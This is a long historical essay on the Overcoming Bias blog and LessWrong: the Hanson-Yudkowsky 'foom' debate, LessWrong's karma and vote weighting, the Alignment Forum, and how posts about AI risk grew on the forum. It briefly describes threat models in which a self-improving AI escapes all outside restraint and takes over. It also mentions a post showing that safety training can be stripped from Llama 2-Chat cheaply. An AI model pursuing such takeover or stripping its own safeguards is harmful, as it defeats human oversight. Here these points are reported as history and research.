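| Amateurs | Lee Corbin, Hal Finney, Patri Friedman, Chris Hibbert, Peter McCluskey, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 17 |

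These categories are rough. Sandberg was a neuroscientist among philosophers, Angner had trained in both economics and philosophy, and "amateur" covers programmers and a student as well as Yudkowsky. Only eight of the 21 contributors had posted yet, and Hanson wrote all 24 of the economists' posts. The amateurs wrote more than three times as much as the Oxford staff, whose institute was on the masthead.

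Hanson could have gone in almost any row. According to his university home page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he was an economist who had a master's degree in philosophy and had worked for nine years as a research programmer. He knew Bostrom, Finney, Sandberg and Yudkowsky from the Extropians list, and he wrote papers on prediction markets with Wolfers, Zitzewitz and Hibbert. In 2003 American senators denounced his plan for a market in forecasts of political events. He thinks the publicity helped him win tenure two years later, which left him free to start a blog. In 2006 he linked the blog's contributors much as Crane's high producers had linked the rural sociologists.

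These groups could share a blog because they were all interested in human error, and the subject did not belong to any one field. Economists wanted to know why managers and voters ignore useful information. Kahane, a philosopher, wrote about whether self-deception makes people happier. Yudkowsky hoped that people could train their reasoning as they train their muscles.

Most of them also thought of beliefs as probabilities that a person should revise by Bayes' theorem. Several were interested in a 1976 result by the economist Robert Aumann. He proved that two people who reason perfectly, start with the same probabilities and then learn different things must have equal estimates if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Hanson had planned a book on what this implies for ordinary arguments. In December 2006 Shackel replied that some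 disagreements are reasonable, because people have evidence and insights that they can't put into words, and Finney and Yudkowsky each posted on the same theme within the week. The following June, Shackel organised a conference at the institute on Bayesian approaches to agreement.

Contributors did not have to take a position on AI. It appears in none of the first 48 post titles, so a philosopher could write about the placebo effect without caring that another contributor expected a Singularity.

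### Was the blog a trading zone?

The historian of physics Peter Galison studied such mixed groups in *Image and Logic* (1997), asking how theorists, experimenters and engineers, with different training and standards of proof, managed to build radar and particle detectors together. He compared them to peoples who trade without sharing a language, and called the place where such groups meet a "trading zone". Traders can agree on the terms of an exchange while disagreeing about what the goods mean, and they often develop a pidgin, a simplified language for doing business. When a generation grows up speaking a pidgin, it can become a creole, which is a full language.

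In the blog's first week, its contributors disagreed about what a bias is. On 25 November Bostrom defined it as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes someone's beliefs in one direction. The next day Hanson argued for "cheaply avoidable error" instead, and Yudkowsky wrote that observed patterns of error are a better guide to biases than any definition. All three kept using the word without ever agreeing on its meaning.

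Newcomers soon found the contributors hard to follow. Fifty days after the launch, when Overcoming Bias had 101 posts and 1,392 comments, one reader asked why everyone was so interested in Bayesianism. Another had understood the discussion only after reading every post from the beginning. But much of the contributors' vocabulary came straight from statistics and decision theory, which many of them already knew, so they had less need than Galison's physicists and engineers to invent a shared language.

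In its first year Overcoming Bias had half a million visits and more than 12,000 comments, but Hanson found it "less of a conversation than I'd hoped, even among blog coauthors". He doubted that others would build on ideas he posted there, and cut his own posts from six a week to three. Yudkowsky was by then posting every day, mostly the linked essays on reasoning and AI that became the Sequences. By late 2008 one commenter was calling the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show".

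Overcoming Bias was therefore a trading zone mainly in its first months. After that, most of the exchange was between two writers and their readers. Those readers had often learned to talk about priors and biases from the blog itself, so they are the closest parallel here to the generation that turns a pidgin into a creole.

### The debate over "foom"

In November 2008 the two main bloggers, Hanson and Yudkowsky, argued at length about whether an AI with general intelligence could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called going "foom", and so outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the posts and a selection of the comments.

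Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and when this loop is short and the help is strong, a set of tools can improve together in a burst. Hanson counted at most three such bursts that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to create such a burst in private, keep the main improvements for itself and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

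His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few groups have had such a lead in such a general technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to take over the world if nobody should have expected it of Engelbart's team.

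Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly enough into the team's ability to make tools. The mouse might help an engineer work faster, but the engineer still had the same brain. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the thing doing the redesigning. He called the speed of this feedback "recursivity".

A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let I be an AI's skill at improving AI, and let a measure how much each gain in skill helps with the next:

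dI/dt = I^a

If I starts at 1 and a is 0.5, skill reaches 36 after ten units of time. If a is 1, growth is exponential and skill reaches about 22,000 in the same time. If a is 1.5, the equation gives infinite skill after only two units, so in reality growth would continue until something outside the equation stopped it. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving system would probably either stall or grow explosively, since it was unlikely to land in the narrow range where growth is fast but manageable. He also pointed to evolution, which had applied roughly the same kind of pressure to the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans. Human brains ended up three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the gap in what the two species can do is far larger than that.

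Hanson replied that anyone can make a model go to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out the rest. In a real economy dozens of such loops run at once, many with diminishing returns, and together they have nearly always produced steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He had estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 or 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 250 the first time and 60 the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

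Hanson also expected extraordinary growth. He thought it would most likely come from brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer, because firms could then copy skilled workers as cheaply as software. (Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for this the same year.) But he expected the growth to be spread across many firms trading with one another, as industrial growth had been.

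His reason was specialisation. A modern firm buys nearly everything it uses from others who are better at making it, and a project that kept its methods secret would have to do all that work itself. Competitors also copy each other. On 16 November Hanson listed 15 factors that determine how far a winner gets ahead. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. He thought early life had eliminated all its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky doubted this would hold for AIs, because one AI might be unable to use what another had learned if their designs differed. The leading project could make copies of its own AI, and would have little reason to trade with slower rivals.

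Hanson saw less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it would be very dangerous and that somebody should work on making it friendly. They mainly disagreed about whether the growth would stay inside one project.

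A dispute about evidence lay behind this. Hanson trusted generalisations that economists had already tested on many cases, and he wanted Yudkowsky's ideas to pass similar tests before they were applied to something so remote. Yudkowsky thought the past was a poor guide here, because every earlier improvement had come from evolution or human brains, and neither had been able to redesign itself in this way. Both had a point, since an argument with no track record deserves a low probability, but a record that contains no self-redesigning minds cannot show what one would do. The answer depended on the size of a, which nobody could measure in 2008.

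The answer mattered for policy. If growth spreads, people can rely largely on law, property and trade, which already let strangers with different values live together. If one project outgrows everyone else, nothing outside it can restrain its AI, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals the builders gave that AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other even when they used the same words. Hanson's list of factors had used "friendliness" for the worry that one competitor would dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that he meant an AI's final values, and that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly. He wrote that, after two years on the same blog, the mistake seemed to show "very little familiarity with my positions". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. He also added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list, and Yudkowsky accepted every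 factor already on it.

Neither man conceded much more than that. In his closing post, Hanson complained that there was not much of a core argument to answer. In his own, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky repeated that an AI would probably leap far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours, but admitted that he had not laid out the full case. Their continued disagreement was awkward by the standard both men took from Aumann's theorem, and each wrote posts trying to explain it.

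The debate stayed in circulation because Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published it as a free book in 2013. It has 62 chapters, 30 by Hanson and 27 by Yudkowsky. The book also includes the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to put his case in the economists' terms of returns on investment. Newcomers could read the whole argument in order, whereas the equivalent material on the mailing lists was scattered among thousands of other messages.

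### The split

Yudkowsky was already planning to leave when the debate began. In *Whither OB?*, posted on 17 November 2008, he announced that he would stop posting daily and that Hanson would cut back after their "long-awaited Disagreement about AI". So the disagreement can't have been the main cause of the split, though it may have made parting easier.

He saw three possibilities for the blog, which was getting more than a quarter of a million page views a month. They could find about seven good authors to write one post a week each, open the site to its readers, or close it and keep the archive online. He favoured keeping the blog at a slower pace and starting a community site beside it. The blog's most popular post, after all, had come from an outsider, Kai Chang, who wrote about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture. Several readers were sceptical. One, who read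 the blog for Yudkowsky and to a lesser extent for Hanson, doubted that a "mob-rule forum" would attract other writers of that quality.

The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute both offered money for software. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom then discussed how the new site, LessWrong, should relate to the old one. Yudkowsky moved his old posts there, and the two sites stayed close for a while. In early March 2009 Overcoming Bias (2009) listed LessWrong as its "sister site", and Hanson was writing for both. But Overcoming Bias soon became Hanson's personal blog, and has remained so except for a period from 2012, when three co-bloggers joined him so that he could work on a book.

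In 2006 Hanson decided who could post by reading their essays. On LessWrong, anyone whose comments had earned 20 votes from other readers could publish a post.

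## How did LessWrong's votes and wiki shape its talk of AI risk?

Mailing lists sent every message to every subscriber, who had no way to vote on it. Readers of the Extropians list had to pick from dozens of messages a day by subject line and sender. On LessWrong, readers could vote posts and comments up or down, and the software used the totals to decide what visitors saw first. An unpopular argument could drop out of sight in a day, whereas on SL4 it still reached everyone's inbox. A popular argument on LessWrong stayed easy to find for years.

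### A copy of Reddit

LessWrong opened around the beginning of March 2009. Its developers had copied the code of Reddit, a site where people post links and vote on them, and its first content was Yudkowsky's Sequences. A vote changed the score of a post or comment and also its author's karma, a running total of votes. Under the 20-vote rule, users at first needed karma to post. The front page ranked posts by score and age, so a new post could sit above an older one with more votes, but it soon sank if its first readers did not like it.

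A ranking like this can reinforce itself, because people are more likely to see posts that others have voted for, and can then vote for them too. It is also public, so everyone on LessWrong could see a post's score, whereas a writer on the Extropians list had to guess from the replies how a message had been received.

Voting also helped moderate the site, which had only a few moderators at a time, and they tended to burn out. In 2017 a user commenting on *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview*, a plan for rebuilding the site, wrote that downvotes had been a very good way to enforce the custom of keeping politics to a minimum. As a new reader, the same user had found scores helpful when looking for the best old posts.

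### The wiki as a dictionary

Beside the forum, LessWrong had a wiki that users wrote and revised together and that worked as a dictionary. Someone who mentioned Friendly AI or a seed AI could link to a page on it instead of explaining the term. Mailing-list subscribers had to ask what a term meant or search old threads.

A shared dictionary lets people build on earlier arguments, but it also encourages them to write for readers who already know the words. In a post from 2021–23, one writer argued that AI is dangerous because of the nature of plans. The writer claimed that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some hugely ambitious technology would very probably kill everyone if carried out. The plans were to be "weighted by length, in any extant formal language", a phrase the writer did not explain. Most regulars would have recognised the idea, which comes from a mathematical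 way of giving simpler things higher probability, but a visitor would not have understood it.

The wiki never became as central as the forum. By 2016, according to LessWrong's page on its own history, few people were using it.

### Decline after 2013

According to the same history, the site peaked in 2011–13 at more than 15,000 page views a day, nearly double Overcoming Bias's traffic in late 2008. Its low point came in 2016–17. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to use their money and careers to do as much good as they can), traces the decline to about 2013. By then Yudkowsky was mainly writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, a regular contributor, had started his own blog, Slate Star Codex.

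According to LessWrong's account, many core members had also met in person in the San Francisco Bay Area or were busy with new organisations. Prominent writers also wanted to choose their subjects without considering the forum's limits. So the network did not necessarily shrink when the forum did. Some of its conversation moved out of public view, where Price's scientists had always held theirs.

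Users offered their own explanations in 2017. One regretted losing people who were lazy, insightful, unusual and fond of arguing, and partly blamed ideologically committed newcomers who had pulled the site in other directions. Another pointed out that academics get funding and doctorates for their work, while forum writers get only enjoyment. This user thought writers would rather see the names of people who liked a post than an anonymous total.

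### The relaunch and the weighting of votes

In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong and rebuilt it, giving the site its first full-time developers (Bloom 2019, *A Brief History of LessWrong*). In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves reported that almost every volunteer who tried to work on the old Reddit code had given up. In March 2018 users voted on moving the new version to the old address. Activity recovered, and by 2025 the site had close to 1.7 million visits a month.

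The team wanted trusted users' votes to count for more. Their first idea was "Eigenkarma", in which the weight of your vote depends on how many trusted users have voted for you. If v<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times user j has upvoted user i, and c is a constant that sets the scale, then i's weight is

w<sub>i</sub> = c × Σ<sub>j</sub> v<sub>ij</sub>w<sub>j</sub>

Each person's weight depends on everyone else's, but a computer can solve for all the weights at once. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in much the same way, giving more weight to links from important pages.

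One user predicted that people would cheat by colluding, and another replied that PageRank had survived far more determined cheats. A third wanted all trust to start from a few named accounts, because otherwise one person could open dozens of accounts and have them vote for each other. This user advised the team not to worry if the arrangement seemed unfair.

Others objected to karma itself. Because it is a total, it rewards people who write a great deal. One user suggested a score that allowed for this:

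K = (U − 3D) × P<sup>0.3</sup> / R

U and D are a user's upvotes and downvotes, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is how many times people have read them. Someone who wrote twice as much at the same standard, with the same number of readers each time, would double an ordinary total but raise K by only about 23 percent. Another user replied that dividing by readers would lower the score of anyone whose post attracted a large outside audience.

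The site ended up with a simpler system, in which voting power depends only on total karma. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a normal vote takes one click and is worth 1 point, or 2 from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, worth 1 point from someone with no karma, 2 at 10 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000. The scale rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a strong vote from a user with 500,000 karma counts less than three times as much as one from a user with 1,000.

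Suppose ten newcomers like a comment and two veterans with 10,000 karma each dislike it. Leaving out the writer's own vote, the score depends on how they click:

| How they vote | Newcomers | Veterans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one point | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Newcomers have no karma, everyone clicks once | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Newcomers have no karma, veterans vote strongly | +10 | −18 | −8 |
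| Newcomers have 10 karma each, everyone votes strongly | +20 | −18 | +2 |

Two veterans casting strong votes can therefore outvote ten complete beginners, but not ten people who have each written a few well-liked comments and also cast strong votes. The site also strongly upvotes each new post on its author's behalf, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points and a beginner's starts at 1.

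A user who asked why the site was not more egalitarian was told that the vote weights were meant partly to stop waves of new users from swamping its culture. The weights' everyday effect depends on how sparingly members use strong votes. One user checked six weeks of votes and found strong votes on no more than about 2 percent of comments and between 5 and 25 percent of posts. Another, whose strong vote was worth 10, rarely used it on comments because most comments score between 0 and 10. But the user who checked the votes also admitted to often casting strong votes during disputes over the community's norms. The weights probably matter more when members disagree about how the site should run than on an ordinary day.

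### The Alignment Forum, tags and first posts

The team behind the relaunched LessWrong also set up the Alignment Forum, a separate site for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Every post there also appears on LessWrong, where most of the discussion happens. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by a member of the site's team, explains that the separate version exists mainly so that researchers can send colleagues a link without explaining the odd topics on the rest of LessWrong. The Forum presents part of an informal network more formally, and readers can still follow a link back to the LessWrong discussion.

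Writers and readers can label a post with tags such as "AI" or "Rationality", and the wiki has merged with these tags. *History of Less Wrong*, an old wiki page by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, now appears under the heading "Wikitags". A tag page can both define a term and list the posts about it. Readers can add points to a tag or subtract them, which moves posts with that tag up or down on their own front page.

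Moderators also read each newcomer's first contribution and decide whether it meets the site's standards, much as Hanson had vetted would-be authors for Overcoming Bias.

### A separate vote for agreement

An upvote could mean that a reader found a comment useful, thought it well argued, or agreed with it. In January 2022 the LessWrong team tried to separate these meanings on one discussion page, *Open Thread Jan 2022 Vote Experiment* (2022), by letting people rate comments on several scales, including truth and clarity. One user expected that worrying about all the scales would make their comments worse, and asked for a way to hide every score except karma.

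The version that went live on all new comment threads on 24 June 2022 had just two scales. The karma vote still set a comment's position and its writer's karma, and a second vote recorded agreement or disagreement without affecting either. A comment could now score well on karma and badly on agreement, so readers could recognize a good argument for an unpopular view.

Some users objected to the separate agreement vote. One could not tell what a score of +8 for karma and −9 for agreement meant, since it did not show how many people had cast both votes. Another worried that people would click a disagree button instead of writing a reply, which would have forced them to work out exactly what they disagreed with. A third thought agreement should affect the ranking, because a true comment is more worth reading than a false one. A supporter of the separate vote answered that if comments rise because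 readers already believe them, the forum drifts towards an echo chamber.

The change applied to comments but not to posts, which competed for the front page. A reader who disagreed with a post had no separate button for saying so.

### What experiments show about voting

Early votes can change later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias* on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. In a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments, they gave some a false upvote and others a false downvote at random, and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than an untouched one, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. A false downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough corrective upvotes to cancel them out.

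At least part of this effect was a change of opinion, because similar people voted more favourably when they saw a favourable score. The false votes might instead have drawn different voters, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could follow the same users over time and found little sign of this.

According to MIT News, the effect also varied by subject, with readers following earlier votes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, information technology or general news. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who was not on the team, wondered whether the lean towards positive votes was specific to that site. Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran random-vote experiments on Reddit, whose code LessWrong was first built on, and found that small manipulations affected ratings there as well (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*).

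In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided them at random among eight separate "worlds", each with its own running count. All the counts started at zero, so the researchers could compare how the same songs did in each world.

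The group that could not see any counts served as a measure of quality, because its members had not influenced each other. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular than in that group, and unpopular songs were less popular. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. To measure this, the researchers averaged the difference in each song's share of downloads across every pair of worlds. The average was larger than the difference between random halves of the uninfluenced group, so chance differences in taste could not explain it.

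In the first run of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters inverted the popularity chart for 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

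LessWrong's front page is more like the single column than the grid. If its readers behave like the people in these experiments, the fate of a middling post depends a good deal on who happens to see it in its first hour. That would make the veterans' head start of 9 points more important, because it comes when a score is most likely to influence others.

But nobody in these studies was trying to settle an argument. The music listeners could not talk to each other, whereas a LessWrong reader who thinks a popular post is wrong can explain why directly underneath it. The studies also counted every vote and download equally, while LessWrong lets users cast strong votes. Some LessWrong users deliberately vote against the herd. One commenter on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) described deciding what score a comment deserved and then voting to bring it there, so that a comment worth 10 but standing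 at 18 would get a strong downvote. Enough voters like that would cancel the effect of lucky early votes. It is also unclear how the news site's results apply to AI risk, which is partly about information technology, where the site's readers did not herd, and partly about politics, where they did.

Herding amplifies early votes, which could favor a clever objection as easily as the majority's opinion. The experiments show that scores are a noisy guide to what readers would have thought on their own, but they don't show that votes enforce an opinion. That would require evidence that posts of equal quality score differently depending on which side they take, and none of the teams looked for it.

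### How AI took over the forum

In 2021 no main topic made up more than 30 percent of the site's posts. From April 2022 the number of posts about AI rose sharply while the numbers for most other topics stayed level, and the front page was often almost entirely about AI. AI's share was even higher among posts with more karma, so voters were at least not resisting the change.

*So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* gives several reasons for the amount of AI content on LessWrong. In April Yudkowsky had published a despairing post about humanity's chances, and soon followed it with a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out at about the same time. New training programmes were also beginning to produce full-time safety researchers, who had findings to post.

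Readers complained that they could no longer keep up. One had almost stopped reading AI posts because few of them cited earlier work, so even with the shared vocabulary it was impossible to tell at a glance whether the writer had a new idea or was reinventing an old one. Another, who had no technical background, found the posts so frightening that hiding the AI tag was not enough. Readers' votes had never been the only thing that decided what appeared on the front page. The team worried that people with other interests would leave, and in January 2023 it began to promote posts on rationality and on how the world works.

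In 2025 a group of researchers studied these AI posts, using 884 that remained after cleaning. All were tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" and came from the year before or the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Reading a sample closely, the researchers found two ways of talking about danger. One was abstract and philosophical, and dealt with future machines whose own goals might lead them to destroy humanity, as in the argument about random plans. The other was tangible and experimental, and mostly concerned people misusing existing systems. In one such post, researchers showed that anyone with a single graphics processor and less than $200 could remove the safety training from the model Llama 2-Chat.

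To sort all 884 posts, they wrote 32 example sentences for each type and used a small language model to measure how close each post was in meaning to each sentence. A post's score for a type was

0.7 × its closest match + 0.3 × its average match

and the higher of the two scores decided the type. The researchers checked this on 40 posts that three people had also classified. The program matched the verdict they reached after discussion in 85 percent of cases. Before the discussion, any two of the three had agreed about 80 percent of the time, so the task was hard for people as well.

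The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent in the year after. When the researchers dropped the 45 percent of posts that the program classified with the least confidence, the average shifted toward the tangible by 0.41 standard deviations, so a typical post from the second year was more tangible than about two-thirds of those from the first. The shift around GPT-4's release in March 2023 was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and was not statistically significant when the researchers kept only the clearest cases. Abstract posts remained the majority throughout.

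This is decent evidence that members talked differently once they had a working system to test, but it is weaker evidence of why. New researchers were joining the site during these two years, and the analysis did not separate established members who changed their subject from newcomers who brought their own. The researchers also reported that up to 94 percent of authors wrote posts of both types, and concluded that the forum had not split into camps. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. About 450 authors wrote these posts, an average of two each, so nearly every author would have had to write exactly one of each type. Perhaps a single post could count towards both. Among the most clear-cut posts, the overlap fell to 2.3 percent, though an author with only one such post could not have overlapped.

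The researchers collected upvotes and authors' karma along with the texts. They used upvotes to choose some of the posts for close reading, but did not report whether voters favoured one way of talking over the other.

### Quality control or house opinion?

Users who defend weighted votes see them as quality control, because they think people who have written many well-liked posts are better at recognising another. The EA Forum adopted LessWrong's system, and in April 2025 *Poll*, a thread there, asked whether it did more good than harm. Toby Tremlett argued that the weights helped keep moderation manageable and that posts with scores below zero usually deserved them. He denied that users often buried good posts with strong downvotes, and said that when he saw it happen, he strongly upvoted the post.

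Critics answer that being well liked is different from being good, and that a group that gives extra votes to people it already likes will come to hear its own opinions back. In response to *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one reader protested that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. *Revisiting the karma system* reported that its writer's strong vote was worth 5 points, and nearly 6, after fewer than a dozen posts. Defenders had said that the flattening scale would prevent such concentration. The writer was mainly concerned about posts, but added that comments attract much less interest, so one or two strong votes can make a comment stand out.

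That last point seems right for LessWrong too. GreaterWrong, another way to read the forum, ranks posts by score, and in 2025 the leading posts had more than 350 points. A strong vote of 9 makes little difference to a post like that. But it can decide the order of replies in an ordinary thread, or whether a new post gets noticed.

The same ranking counts against the harsher versions of the criticism, because it shows that voters reward some kinds of dissent. Seven neighbouring entries near the top had between 365 and 387 points, and five of them were about AI. One of the five argued against AI control, a popular branch of safety research on how to keep even untrustworthy systems from doing harm. Another predicted slower progress than many members expected. A third criticised in detail the forecasting models behind "AI 2027", a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast.

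All three posts, however, were about how soon powerful AI will arrive or how best to prepare for it. A fairer test would be an equally careful post arguing that worry about AI risk is misplaced. For comments, agreement votes could help show whether readers upvote those they think are wrong as often as those they think are right. In 2022, one user offered to bet that a comment's upvote and agreement scores would usually go together.

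## How did the lists and blogs recruit people?

At first, people found the lists and blogs largely by luck. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early SL4 subscriber describes coming across the Extropians in the late 1990s but no longer remembers how. The subscriber's best guess is that it involved a link on Slashdot, a technology news site, and something to do with nanobots or cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them.

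This person took about two decades to become a regular writer on AI safety. When SL4's chat channel faded, the writer got busy with other things but still followed Overcoming Bias and the early LessWrong, mostly as a reader. The writer then moved to Berkeley and met other members in person, living in a group house with Michael Anissimov, another SL4 veteran, and going to parties at weekends. The writer began posting seriously about AI safety only after LessWrong relaunched in 2017.

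Crane would probably have counted such a person as a transient, someone who contributes little and leaves. But anyone can read a public list or blog without posting, so a lapsed member can come back years later and still know the arguments. A scientist who fell out of touch with one of Price's groups would have stopped receiving the drafts.

### From volunteer to staff

Anissimov advanced much faster. In May 2004 Tyler Emerson, the Singularity Institute's new executive director, posted its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), to SL4. He announced that Anissimov, an active volunteer for two years, was now the institute's advocacy director and would represent it at conferences.

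Other subscribers could follow the same route. Volunteers met in a chat room every Sunday evening to plan work. The institute was also looking for software engineers to help build a Friendly AI, and the requirements were on SL4's wiki. Emerson wrote that volunteers who qualified might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time. The team had two confirmed members so far, including Yudkowsky.

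In the bulletin, Emerson also thanked nine volunteers and nine donors for March and April. One donor had given $7,000, but the five monthly donors gave $280 a month between them. The institute was trying to raise $10,000, with matching gifts, towards what Emerson called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The bulletin ended with the line "The movement for a safe singularity advances by word of mouth" and a request that readers pass it on.

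### Shane Legg and the limits of recruitment

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also argued with Yudkowsky on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence that was separate from SL4. In 2003 they argued about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who became Legg's doctoral supervisor. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so Hutter also described AIXI-tl, a version with limits on running time and program length.

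Yudkowsky said there was a fair challenge, with success measured purely by reward, that a human could win and AIXI-tl could not. Legg guessed that it involved statements of the kind the logician Kurt Gödel constructed, which are true but unprovable within a given system of mathematics, and that perhaps AIXI would have to say which were true and earn a reward for each correct answer.

Yudkowsky replied that this wouldn't work. Gödel showed that if the system is consistent, then his statement is true and the system can't prove it. The system can prove that conditional itself, so humans have no special access to the truth. People believe that mathematics is consistent because nobody has found a contradiction yet, and AIXI-tl could learn from experience in the same way. After a few punishments for wrong answers, it would work out how the person setting the questions decided what was true. Yudkowsky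 expected it to beat humans at the game.

His own challenge used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He objected that AIXI cannot reason properly about a world that contains agents like itself.

Crane's researchers exchanged this sort of criticism in private, and one of the two men in this argument had no degree. The exchange did not make Legg a follower. In a blog post written before DeepMind existed, he described the institute's plan, as it looked from outside, as a single centrally coordinated project to build a provably safe system. He thought betting on one such project would almost certainly fail, and he wanted the institute to act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping any that made no progress.

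Legg still kept in touch with transhumanists. On 31 October 2009 he spoke to 50 people at a transhumanist group's meeting at Birkbeck College in London. The last of his 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, according to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009). That year he also met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. He is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*.

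*Shane Legg* records that he worked at Webmind, an AI start-up founded by Ben Goertzel, before his doctorate, so it would be too much to say that the lists recruited him into AI. Goertzel was one of the big names of that period, according to the SL4 memoir. The lists gave Legg, who was already interested in general intelligence, people to argue with about its dangers.

### Why Yudkowsky began to teach

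SL4 attracted people who accepted that AI was dangerous, but few of them could help with the problem. Deku-shrub and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's repeated frustration with subscribers who could not reason in ways he found obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, then went largely quiet to work on AI safety alone. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required. He meant to continue until there was a self-sustaining culture, so that he could return to research while still finding and training new researchers.

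LessWrong users wrote this history years later, and it may make a gradual change of interest look planned. The SL4 memoir gives the events in the same order, though.

The history treats the Sequences as a training course for future colleagues. They deal mainly with common reasoning errors and how to avoid them, so a reader could find them useful without having any opinion about AI. Some of the first LessWrong users came from SL4, but most readers of the new site could join in without passing a test of shock levels.

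Critics have suggested that the emphasis on rationality was meant to attract people who would have laughed at a site about an AI apocalypse. *Timeline of the rationality community* mentions a ban on discussing Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute when LessWrong opened. That fits the critics' suspicion, but the ban could also have been meant to keep Yudkowsky's favourite subject from swamping a new forum.

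If the purpose was to make readers worry about AI, the results by 2012 were modest. In that year's LessWrong survey, 23 percent of nearly 1,200 respondents chose an engineered pandemic as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, while 14.5 percent chose environmental collapse and 13.5 percent chose unfriendly AI. About a quarter of respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences. At least three-quarters of those who answered a question about donations had given nothing in the past year to the Singularity Institute or its sister organisation for teaching rationality.

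A small institute, however, needed only a few researchers and donors, and a large audience made it more likely that some would turn up. One LessWrong user still criticized the method, arguing that well-educated readers would find little new in the Sequences, while the people who could benefit most lacked the education to follow them. The user also thought the most important conclusion, that people should care about the safety of advanced AI, got lost among essays on minor points of rationality.

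### Fiction as an entrance

The institute had tried to reach people through popular fiction before LessWrong existed. In 2004 it planned a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to coincide with the film *I, Robot*, based on Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must obey three moral laws. Emerson asked for designers, writers and people who could get the site to the top of search results for the film, so that filmgoers would read why such laws might fail.

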